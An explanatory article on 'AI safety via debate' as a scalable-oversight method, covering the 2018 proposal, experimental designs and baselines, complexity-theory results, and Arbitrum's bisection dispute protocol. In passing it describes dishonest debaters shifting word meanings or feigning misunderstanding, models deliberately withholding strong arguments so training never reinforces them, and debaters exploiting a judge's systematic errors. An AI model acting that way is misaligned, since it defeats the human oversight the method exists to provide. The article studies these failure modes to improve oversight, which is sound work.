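# Debate before a judge as a test of hard-to-verify questions

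## How a debate is set up and what the judge decides

In AI safety research, debate is a contest in which two debaters defend opposing answers to a question and a judge, who knows less than either of them, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that understand a subject better than their supervisors do. OpenAI's post announcing the idea, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. Jurors may be able to tell which expert has the better argument even though they could not have done the analysis themselves.

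Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent. This works as long as people can recognise a good output. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a photograph, and can judge others they cannot perform, such as a robot attempting a backflip. But on some tasks, even a fully explained answer may hide a flaw too subtle for a person to spot. Developers could train a second system to point out flaws, but an alleged flaw may be just as hard to judge, and so may any objection to it. Debate continues this exchange of criticisms until the person has heard enough to decide. Researchers call the broader problem scalable oversight.

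### The 2018 game

Irving and colleagues set out five steps, for two debaters they call Alice and Bob:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. (The two answers may be the same.)
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

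The judge also needs instructions, and the suggested wording is roughly that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing. The fifth step gives the debaters opposed rewards so that each has a reason to expose the other's lies. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest would require a definition of honesty to base the reward on, which nobody has, and two debaters with a shared reward could settle on a consistent pair of lies.

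"AI safety via debate" illustrates the setup with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. A judge who hears only that answer can't tell whether somewhere better exists. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

A judge could feel quite sure at several points in a debate. After Bob's opening, Bali may seem clearly right because the judge has forgotten about the passport. After Alice's reply, Alaska seems right because the judge has never heard of the expedited service. Both times, the judge is confident only because they haven't heard the next point. So the debate continues even if the judge feels convinced, until the debater who is behind expects no further statement to change the judge's mind and resigns. If each new statement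 still swings the judge to the other side when the debate reaches its limit, the debate has not converged. One can check for this by asking the judge's opinion during the debate.

Nobody in the example lists everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or the weather in Alaska in February. The debate follows one line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses. If Alice had answered "Wait, no...Hawaii!" then Bob should win, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Between friends planning a trip this would be an absurd rule, because people learn things as they talk. It makes sense only for debaters who have already found their best arguments. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which is far too big to show anyone. A single path through that tree, if strong opponents chose it, is evidence about the rest, much as an amateur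 can watch two professionals play one game of Go and form a fair idea of who is better. (In an idealised version, Irving and colleagues proved, this lets a judge limited to quick checks settle an enormous class of problems.)

It also follows that one flaw in Alice's argument is enough for Bob to win. He can ignore nine of her points and win by refuting the tenth, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would find this unintuitive and go on believing whichever point had moved them most.

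### Who picks the sides, and who speaks first

In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Its designers count this as a merit because the rules don't assign anyone to fool a person. For their experiments, however, they assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, since human volunteers might otherwise both prefer to tell the truth, which would leave lying untested. If the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and a system trained to optimal play should end up honest.

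That arrangement is an assigned debate, in which the organiser gives each side its answer. The debater defending the correct answer is called honest and the one defending an incorrect answer dishonest, whatever either of them privately believes. In an open debate, a debater chooses its answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied a version in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it prefers and the other, the antagonist, defends the opposite one. They did this by reusing assigned debates and counting as protagonist whichever debater held the answer that the same model gives when shown only the question. An assigned debate measures whether a judge can tell right from wrong when each has an advocate. An open debate is closer to how people would use the method, and it allows a more specific test of whether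 the judge notices when the stronger system has picked the wrong answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) loosened the roles further in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their proposer writes a solution, and the critic may attack it or agree with it. Both can therefore win, so the debate is no longer zero-sum.

Turn order matters less, but it can still skew a result. If the debaters alternate, the second speaker has seen the first speaker's latest point and gets the last word. Irving and colleagues suggested having both speak at once, running each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side a few extra points, as in Go. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used simultaneous turns throughout because earlier evidence had suggested that judges favour the second speaker. Kenton and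 colleagues, however, had found no significant difference between the two styles in 2024. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used simultaneous openings and alternating turns afterwards. They also held back each speech from the judge until both were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the judge could have guessed from the timing who was lying.

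### What to compare a debate with

If judges pick the right side 80 per cent of the time, whether that is good depends on how often they would have been right without the debate.

The obvious comparison for a debate is the judge answering alone. In experiments where only the debaters can read an article, the judge can answer without the article, which a useful debate should beat, or with it, which is a much higher standard. Kenton and colleagues ran both comparisons. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate, and used the judge's prior opinion as the comparison.

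The other usual comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single adviser tries to convince the judge of one answer, and a coin flip decides whether that answer is the correct one. The judge can question the adviser. The adviser gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. The coin flip imitates the worst case of training on human feedback, in which people cannot tell true outputs from false ones and the training rewards sounding truthful. Consultancy makes the resulting dishonesty explicit by assigning the adviser the wrong answer half of the time.

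Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat. Suppose the judge believes the adviser with probability p, whether or not the adviser is right. The judge then scores p when the adviser defends the correct answer and 1 − p otherwise. These average to one half for any p, so the judge does no better than guessing, however gullible or cynical. Kenton and colleagues conceded that consultancy was probably a weak baseline for this reason, and Elasky and colleagues object that making an adviser defend an answer it would not endorse handicaps it.

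In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) named the alternative, in which the adviser chooses what to argue for. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge who always believes the adviser now scores 90 per cent without contributing anything. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide in open formats, and the better measure is judges' accuracy in cases where the adviser or protagonist chose wrongly.

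Debate can also be compared with what Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) call double consultancy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither advocate has seen the other's case. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy should therefore come from refutation.

### Why the experimenters must know the answer

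Computing any of these scores requires knowing which side was right, but debate is meant for questions where nobody knows. Experimenters therefore test it on questions that have a ground truth, a correct answer they know independently of the debate, and they hide that answer from the judge.

Michael and colleagues used questions about short science-fiction stories that all readers with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, so the debaters had evidence that the judge could not see. This information gap stands in for the ability gap that motivates the method, where the debaters reason better than the judge from the same evidence. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

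Barnes, Christiano and colleagues preferred physics puzzles in their late 2019 work at OpenAI, described in *Writeup*. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. They wanted questions that careful judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right, with one answer that is clearly correct to anyone who understands the problem. Several candidates didn't meet these criteria. Videos settled what a slinky does in one puzzle, but none of the debaters could find a compelling explanation of why. Other puzzles turned out to be underspecified when someone tried to argue the wrong side and found a reasonable case for a second answer.

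Excluding such questions is sensible experimental practice, but it means the evidence comes from more clear-cut questions than many of those people would like to settle. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made this complaint about the 2024 experiments, which used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, while real answers can be "very gray". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests checking human judges against known answers in fields like mathematics and warns that the result may not carry over.

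### A verdict or a reward

One can take the judge's decision as the answer or use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by making rewarded behaviour more likely. The second use is the main purpose of the 2018 proposal. A system trained this way can stop after step 2 and answer a question without a debate, because training has shaped its answers to survive one.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for example, one model learns both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times. The writer's reward, r, is the share of votes for the solution, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the solution, the writer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The problems have reference answers, but the researchers used them only to measure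 how well debate training was going. Where such answers are available, one would train on them directly, without a judge.

A judge's mistakes matter differently depending on whether people use the verdicts as answers or to train the debaters. If people simply accept the verdicts of a judge who is wrong in one case out of twenty, one answer in twenty will be wrong. In training, the debaters get thousands of attempts at finding whatever makes that judge err. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training and worry about the systematic ones. This is why Kenton and colleagues in 2024 called their results, which came from models with no debate training, only a proxy for debate as a training method.

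### Four premises

The 2018 proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They offer some evidence for it, and say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. The claim bundles together several conditions, and the case for trusting a debate needs all of them:

1. The judge can decide the last narrow disagreement.
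2. The debaters' words can be pinned to one meaning.
3. The honest side can find the flaw in a false case.
4. Training, or some other incentive, produces something close to best play.

Even if Bali is the better choice in the vacation example, the judge may still choose Alaska. Bob needs the point about expedited passports to win, and this can fail in four ways. The judge may not believe that the service exists. Alice may say that by "in time" she meant next week. Bob may never have heard of the service, or may have had no reason to look for it.

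Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it to a single inference: if forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, then the free functor is unique. A person who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy. Some unease is justified, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and outside mathematics the final disagreement is seldom so clear.

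Actual debates show why the condition about words is needed. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters would pretend not to understand a question, or claim to have meant whatever was most convenient at that moment. Buhl and colleagues describe a subtler form, in which a large claim rests on several smaller ones, called subclaims, and a key term changes meaning between them. Each subclaim is true under its own meaning of the term, but the overall argument is invalid, and a judge who sees only the last disputed subclaim cannot notice the change.

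Finding the flaw in an argument is harder than knowing that there is one. Barnes and colleagues say a "key requirement" is that the honest debater can focus on the faulty part of the argument and have that part decide the debate. A physicist may be certain that a perpetual-motion machine cannot work and still need a long time to work out which gear the inventor has misdescribed. If the judge treats an argument as sound until someone shows a flaw in it, the inventor wins until the physicist finds that gear.

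The premise about best play is the easiest to overlook because the theory tends to assume it. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would be honest at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing only their own. They also described how training might fail to stay at an equilibrium. Both debaters might become honest and, without practice, forget how to catch lies, after which one could go back to lying and win for a while. Buhl and colleagues add that a model might deliberately avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them.

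Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, question whether debaters can learn good play from verdicts. They point out that the existence of a winning honest strategy does not imply that anyone can find it. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's standard and have to infer it from successive verdicts. They construct cases where opposed debaters never learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Even for cooperating debaters, a few wrong verdicts can lead to many more mistakes. Some problems that a learner could master with d mistakes under a perfect judge force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k when k verdicts are wrong.

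## Settling a claim that takes too long to check

Some answers come from computations that the judge has no time to repeat. Debate can still settle them, because the debaters find one small step on which they disagree, and the judge only has to check that step.

Irving and colleagues illustrated this with the example of counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice says there are 169. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't want to do it a thousand times.

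So the judge asks Alice to split her total. She says that 95 of the primes are at most 500 and 74 are above it. These figures do add up to 169, but if the total is wrong then at least one of the two parts must be wrong as well. Bob has done the count himself. He knows that only 73 primes lie between 501 and 1,000, so he names that half. Alice must now split her 74 in the same way, and Bob again names a false part. The debate might go like this:

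| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's two counts | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,000 | 95 + 74 | 95 + 73 | 501–1,000 |
| 2 | 501–1,000 | 37 + 37 | 37 + 36 | 751–1,000 |
| 3 | 751–1,000 | 18 + 19 | 18 + 18 | 876–1,000 |
| 4 | 876–1,000 | 10 + 9 | 9 + 9 | 876–938 |
| 5 | 876–938 | 5 + 5 | 5 + 4 | 908–938 |
| 6 | 908–938 | 3 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 908–923 |
| 7 | 908–923 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 916–923 |
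| 8 | 916–923 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 920–923 |
| 9 | 920–923 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 920–921 |
| 10 | 920–921 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 921 |

After ten halvings, Alice is left claiming that 921 is prime. It is 3 times 307, so Bob wins. The judge has done ten additions and one primality test.

Alice would have done no better by hiding her error somewhere else, or by overstating one half and understating the other. Two correct parts can't add up to an incorrect total, so Bob always has a false part to name. If Alice instead says 168 and gives true counts throughout, then whichever half Bob names, he will end up disputing a true statement about a single number. So she does best to tell the truth at the start.

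Debate saves more work on larger problems. There are about 10^30 numbers of up to 100 binary digits. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes among them takes very roughly 10^15 steps, while the debate takes 100 rounds.

### A trillion steps in forty rounds

The same procedure works for any computation that proceeds step by step. Suppose a program runs for 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion. The debaters agree on the program and its starting state, meaning everything in its memory, but disagree about the final state. Alice says what the state was at the halfway point. If Bob agrees, the error must be in the second half, and if he disagrees, it must be in the first. Either way, the dispute now covers half as many steps, and the debaters still agree on the state at the start of that half and disagree on the state at the end.

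After 40 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge carries it out. Repeating the whole program at one step per second would take about 35,000 years. A program twice as long needs only one more round, so a program with a trillion trillion steps needs about 80 rounds.

Irving and colleagues think that many long arguments can be shortened by having a debater state what the first half of the argument establishes and letting the opponent choose which half to dispute.

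### What a judge with little time can decide

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, gives a way to measure how far this goes. The theory replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. This is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Doubling the length might multiply the work by eight, for example, but wouldn't square it. Three classes of problems matter here:

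- P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by itself.
- NP contains the problems where such an algorithm can check a proposed solution, even if finding one is much harder. Checking that a school timetable has no clashes is quick, while constructing one may not be.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

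PSPACE contains the other two classes and, as far as anyone can tell, is much larger, because a program can reuse memory but not time. Counting the primes of up to 100 bits one by one would take far too long, but the program only has to store the number it has reached and a running total, each about 100 bits long.

Irving and colleagues match three complexity classes to ways of supervising an AI system: P to demonstrating a task, NP to judging finished answers, and PSPACE to debate. They prove that for every problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer when both debaters play optimally.

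The proof treats a debate as a sentence in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. With a single adviser, the answer is yes if there is a statement that convinces the judge. With two debaters and one statement each, the answer is yes if there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, the judge sides with Alice. In the vacation example, there is a destination that the judge prefers to every alternative Bob can name. A judge who can only compare two destinations at a time can therefore find the best one in the world, given perfect debaters. Each further turn adds another alternation. Any fixed number of turns gives a class between NP and PSPACE, and letting the number grow with the length of the question gives PSPACE.

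A sentence of this form can be treated as a game between a "there is" player and a "for every" player. The game has no draws and a finite number of rounds, so one player must have a winning strategy, as the website AIhub explains. The sentence is true exactly when the "there is" player has that strategy.

Every PSPACE problem can take this form, and the proof relies mainly on the halving procedure. "The program gets from state A to state B in 2^40 steps" means the same as "there is a midpoint state such that, for every choice of half, the program gets across that half in 2^39 steps." After 40 halvings, only claims about single steps remain. A program with s bits of memory has only 2^s possible states, so it either stops within 2^s steps or loops forever. At most s halvings are therefore needed, and if the memory is polynomial, so is the length of the debate.

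These debates can't settle questions outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn and remembering only the current one.

Go is an intuitive example. The claim that Black can win from some position means that Black has a move such that, for every reply by White, Black has another move, and so on until Black wins. Nobody can examine all those continuations, but two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game from that position, and a novice can judge it by checking that the moves are legal and counting the score. Irving and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game as its judge.

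If Black has a winning position and blunders, though, White wins the game and the novice draws the wrong conclusion about the position.

The game also has to end in time. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but mathematicians have constructed artificial games of more than 10^47 moves, so the theorem covers only Go with a limit on turns. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater argue that a question is too long for the debate. If the limit is 100 moves, Alice can claim that the game won't be decided by then, and prove it by keeping the game going for 100 moves while Bob tries to win quickly.

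### How little the judge has to read

Even in a halving debate, the judge has to follow every round. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this reading is necessary. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate record combined, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. They represent computations as circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1.

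Suppose Alice claims that the output of a circuit is 0 and Bob claims that it is 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then points to one gate whose value he says doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge looks up the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether they are consistent.

If the true output is 1, Bob can refute Alice's claim that it is 0. If she filled in every gate correctly, he points to the output gate, which reads 1. Otherwise, he points to a false value she entered. If the true output is 0 and Alice has been honest, any gate Bob picks will pass the check.

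Picking out one gate among 2^40 takes 40 bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates. With the three values, the judge reads 43 bits. In general, the judge reads log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a debate that works backwards from the output. When Alice says an AND gate is 0, she points to an input she says is 0, and when Bob says an OR gate is 1, he points to an input he says is 1. Eventually they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge can look up. The judge reads one bit per layer of the circuit plus one at the end. For a circuit of a million gates in 1,000 layers, that is about 1,000 bits, compared with 23 when Alice writes everything out.

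Their main theorem applies the same trick to the judge's own work. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, Alice can write out the computation of the verdict gate by gate in the judge's place, and Bob points to an error if there is one. The computation has polynomial size, so the judge reads at most a constant multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading this few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on the length of the input.

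They also prove that the judge can't do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, could ever look in at most 2^k places. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to look at any of them, so k must be at least log n. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

According to the paper's conclusion, a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is too optimistic, because 20 is roughly log n for a million bits, which is the minimum. If the judge's own computation had n^3 gates, the paper's formula would give 63 queries, which is still very little to read.

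Debate reduces only the judge's work, however. Alice must still carry out the whole computation and write it down, which takes about 137 gigabytes for 2^40 gates at one bit per gate. Bob must go through all of it to find a mistake. Debate query complexity does not measure the length of this record. In a halving debate Alice writes far less, only about 40 intermediate states, but she and Bob must still run the program to find them.

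This is a good trade if human time is the scarce resource, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge reads. But that count may be a poor measure of the time a person needs. Anyone can check an AND gate in a second, while a single step in a legal argument might take an hour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

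### What the theorem assumes

The PSPACE theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice and Bob are assumed to know the state of a program after 2^1000 steps, which no physical computer could work out. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem also doesn't settle whether a dishonest debater gains an advantage once computing power is limited.

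Each step must also be deterministic, meaning it has exactly one correct result. Suppose a program flips a fair coin 40 times and Alice says every flip came up heads. The odds against this are about a trillion to one. But halving leads to a single flip, which could easily have come up heads, so Bob has no false step to point to.

One fix is to make all the random choices in advance and include them in the question. The theorem then applies again, though Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play such a game, especially where small changes have large effects. Alternatively, Bob could point to a quantity that behaves implausibly, such as the share of heads, but Irving and colleagues don't believe that such a quantity always exists. They left the problem open in 2018, and the 2023 paper offers protocols that allow for random steps.

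Finally, the debaters must be able to describe each state briefly enough for the judge to read it. This is easy in prime counting, but a single state in a weather simulation might consist of the temperature, pressure and wind at millions of points. Formally, statements must have polynomial size. In theory, a judge who sees only a few consecutive statements at a time is just as powerful as one who sees the whole debate.

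The debaters also need a clear way to say which part of the problem they mean. This is easy with a range of numbers, which they can cut in half. Halving would also work in principle for the average of a large set of medical records, but the judge would have to understand how each subset was chosen.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The mathematics is much older than the AI proposal. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied abstract computers that alternate between "there is" and "for every" choices. They showed that these machines can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial memory, which is essentially the PSPACE theorem without the debaters.

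*Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the version with two competing provers, one of them honest, to work by Feige and colleagues in the late 1980s. In 1997, Feige and Kilian gave protocols of this kind that solve PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than the usual ones with a single prover. It also matters whether the judge can keep secrets. *Class Description*, an online catalogue entry on these "refereed games", gives PSPACE as the limit when the judge's random choices are public. If the judge can hide information from the provers, the limit rises to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. (Cross-examination, a later addition to AI debate, reaches a class called NEXP, which is at least as large.)

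A 1992 result shows that one untrusted prover is enough for PSPACE if the judge asks the right random questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argue that a second debater is still useful because this result requires a task with an exact mathematical definition. It fails when some steps consult a black box, such as a person's opinion, but efficient checking is still possible in that case if the provers compete.

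In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum apply the theory to a practical problem in which a customer with a weak computer wants to buy computing from several servers but trusts none of them. Their protocols guarantee the customer the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if the customer doesn't know which one. According to *Refereed Learning*, such protocols are simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted server.

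### Disputes on Ethereum

Software already settles disputes about money this way. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain by each running the same computations, which makes computing on it expensive. A rollup runs most computations elsewhere and posts the results to Ethereum. On an "optimistic" rollup, Ethereum accepts a result unless somebody challenges it in time. Arbitrum One, an optimistic rollup, held assets worth $9.99 billion on October 24, 2026, according to *Arbitrum Orbit*, a page on L2BEAT, a site that monitors rollups.

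*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the basic procedure for two parties who disagree about a computation. A referee guides them through a binary search, repeatedly halving the range of disputed steps until they find one where they agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. The referee then carries out that step. Because the full state is too large to post, the parties compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. To pass off a false step, a cheat would need two different states with the same hash, and hash functions are designed to make such pairs practically impossible to find.

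Arbitrum's current version is called BoLD. A validator, someone who vouches for results, posts a claim about the state of the rollup with a bond of 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency. Anyone who disagrees can post a rival claim with a bond of their own. As Arbitrum's *BoLD* explains, the two sides then narrow the dispute in three stages:

1. They find the first block of transactions on which they disagree, out of at most 2^26.
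2. They divide the processing of that block into up to 2^19 large steps and find the one in dispute.
3. They search that large step, which contains up to 2^23 single instructions.

The three stages take at most 68 halvings in total, enough to find one instruction among 2^68, or about 300 billion billion. A small program on Ethereum then executes that instruction to determine who was right. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* lets readers follow recorded disputes from a test network through each stage.

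At the start of each stage, both sides also post a single hash that commits them to their entire sequence of states at that level of detail. Their later claims about midpoints must match it. In effect, Alice has written everything down, as in the 2026 debate protocol, but Ethereum stores only the hash. Without separate stages, she would need a hash for each instruction in a block, and there can be up to 2^42 of them, which is too much to store according to Arbitrum.

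A claim that nobody challenges becomes final after 6.4 days. If someone challenges it, each side's clock runs while that side waits for the other to respond, so refusing to answer doesn't help. If both sides play as slowly as they can, a dispute can last up to 12 days and 17 hours, according to L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One*.

In the tests that Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* describes, the heaviest computation in a dispute cost about $2.50 on a rented server. Bonds require far more money, with another 555 ETH due at the second stage and 79 ETH at the third. They deter people from making false claims just to delay everyone's withdrawals, and only dishonest parties lose them. Defenders receive only 1 per cent of the forfeited money, because with a larger reward an attacker could sometimes profit by posting the honest side's bonds too.

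Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* emphasises that a single honest party is enough to win, but that party needs money. Arbitrum set the bonds so that an attacker has to spend about ten times as much as the defenders. The defenders would still need about $100 million to counter a billion-dollar attack, though they could pool their funds and would get the money back. L2BEAT warns that an attacker could steal funds by exhausting the defenders' resources. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters' resources never run out.

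The protocol also assumes that the program on Ethereum and the validators' software always get the same result from the same instruction. A bug in either could make an honest claim look false. If something goes wrong, nine of the twelve members of an elected Security Council can together change Arbitrum's contracts without delay.

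## What makes an answer provable and what leaves it only plausible

A debater can be right about the number of primes up to 1,000 and still lose. Suppose Alice answers 168 because she once read it in a table. Her answer is true, and the table is a good reason to believe it, but she has never counted the primes herself. When she has to split the total into primes up to 500 and primes above 500, she guesses 96 and 72 instead of the correct 95 and 73. Bob challenges her count for the lower half and goes on to win.

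An answer is provable in a debate if there is an argument for it whose every step the judge can check, and a debater can supply whichever part is disputed. Without such an argument, even a well-founded answer is only plausible to the judge. Alice's answer was true and she had good reason to believe it, but she had no argument of this kind. If the table had contained a misprint, she would have had an equally good reason to believe something false.

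*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) formally defines when a question is provable. The definition starts with a class of debaters, such as all language models of a certain size, and a decomposition, which is a rule that repeatedly splits a question into subclaims until they are small enough for a person to judge. A question is provable for that class if some debater in it would get the question and every subclaim right, down to the smallest. For a family of questions, a decomposition is provable with probability 1 − γ if a single debater in the class does this on at least that share of them. If γ is 0.05, the debater may fail on up to one question in twenty.

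Whether an answer is provable depends on who is debating and how they split the question. For example, halving the range defeats Alice, who relies on her table, but it would not defeat a debater who can count.

Repeatedly halving a program of 2^40 steps produces about 2.2 trillion subclaims. A debate covers only 40 of them, but Alice can't tell in advance which 40, so she must be able to answer any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an AI that can do this in some sense "knows" the answer.

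The definition also counts whatever the human judge would say about a claim at the bottom as the right answer, so a false answer can be provable if people reliably get a certain kind of small claim wrong. A provable answer can still lose under some rules, such as those of prover-estimator debate, in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims. Some provable answers fail there because the arguments for them are too delicate.

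### Two ways of knowing

Barnes and Christiano, who worked on the physics debates at OpenAI, worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning step by step, as in logic or computation, and learning patterns from data and applying them to new cases. Most people, for example, can recognise a friend's voice on the phone from a single word. They are nearly always right, but they couldn't write down an argument that would convince a stranger.

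Debate can mainly test what people or machines know by reasoning, because it works by splitting claims into parts. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will come out cleanly. This feeling is worth something, but it has no parts to dispute. If an opposing debater reports the opposite feeling, the judge can only compare how confident the two sound.

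Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident in a claim even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. Experts think in concepts that compress a great deal, so an argument that is short for them becomes much longer once someone explains every concept. They also often trust those concepts because of long experience, which they would have to convey to the layperson to justify that trust.

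Even in mathematics, an answer can be plausible without being proved. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman recalls describing a research problem to a famous mathematician, who very quickly identified certain hypotheses it would require. Friedman and an adviser had needed several months to reach the same conclusion. Friedman attributes the speed to intuition, built over many years of forming and questioning mental pictures, and not to rapid deduction. Without those months of work, the famous mathematician's opinion would have been excellent evidence but not proof, and a judge who heard the opposite opinion from someone equally famous would have been unable to decide between them.

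Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that much of a model's learned knowledge can also be supported by a long argument in which a person could understand each step, even if the model itself took a shortcut. But the debater has to find that argument, which may look nothing like its own reasons.

### A coin, a slinky, a virus and a forecast

Suppose two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge hasn't. If Alice says heads and Bob says tails, the judge can't tell who is right, even though both debaters know. Irving and colleagues use this example to explain why, in a debate about something too large for a judge to take in, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky, the debaters must be able to show the judge small parts of it that they can't fake.

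It helps a great deal if the judge can see even one piece of the evidence directly. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, argue about whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. Alice can describe any number of pixels without revealing them. If one of her descriptions is false, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can believe her. When they played informally, lying was extremely difficult. Similarly, if either debater could lift a cup and show the coin, there would be little point in lying about it.

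The debaters could answer the slinky puzzle by watching videos, as anyone could, but they couldn't explain the answer. Whether that answer is provable depends on what the judge accepts as a step in the argument. A judge who may watch the video can settle the question in a minute without a debate, but one who has only the debaters' explanations may well prefer a neat wrong one to an honest "I don't know why, but it does." Barnes and colleagues didn't expect or require debate to work in such cases.

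Debate can still test some facts that no one can explain. Doctors can know from trials that a drug works before anyone knows how. Debaters could split the trial evidence into smaller questions, such as how many patients took part, who dropped out and how the researchers measured recovery, and a judge could check each answer against the records.

More evidence would not settle whether viruses are alive. Biologists agree that viruses carry genes, evolve, and can't reproduce without a host cell. Two debaters could accept all of this and still disagree, because the ordinary meaning of "alive" doesn't determine which of these facts should count. There is no true answer to prove until someone picks a definition.

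Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance, as long as they can defend the admission against an opponent. In the vacation example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge doesn't see as offset by some incomparable advantage of Alaska. The danger is that "nobody can know" becomes the safest answer to every question. People would notice if that happened, but they might not notice the opposite failure, where a debater should have admitted ignorance and the opponent couldn't win by saying so.

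Sometimes a person still has to decide, for example, which form to fill in when a laboratory's rules for shipping "living organisms" don't mention viruses.

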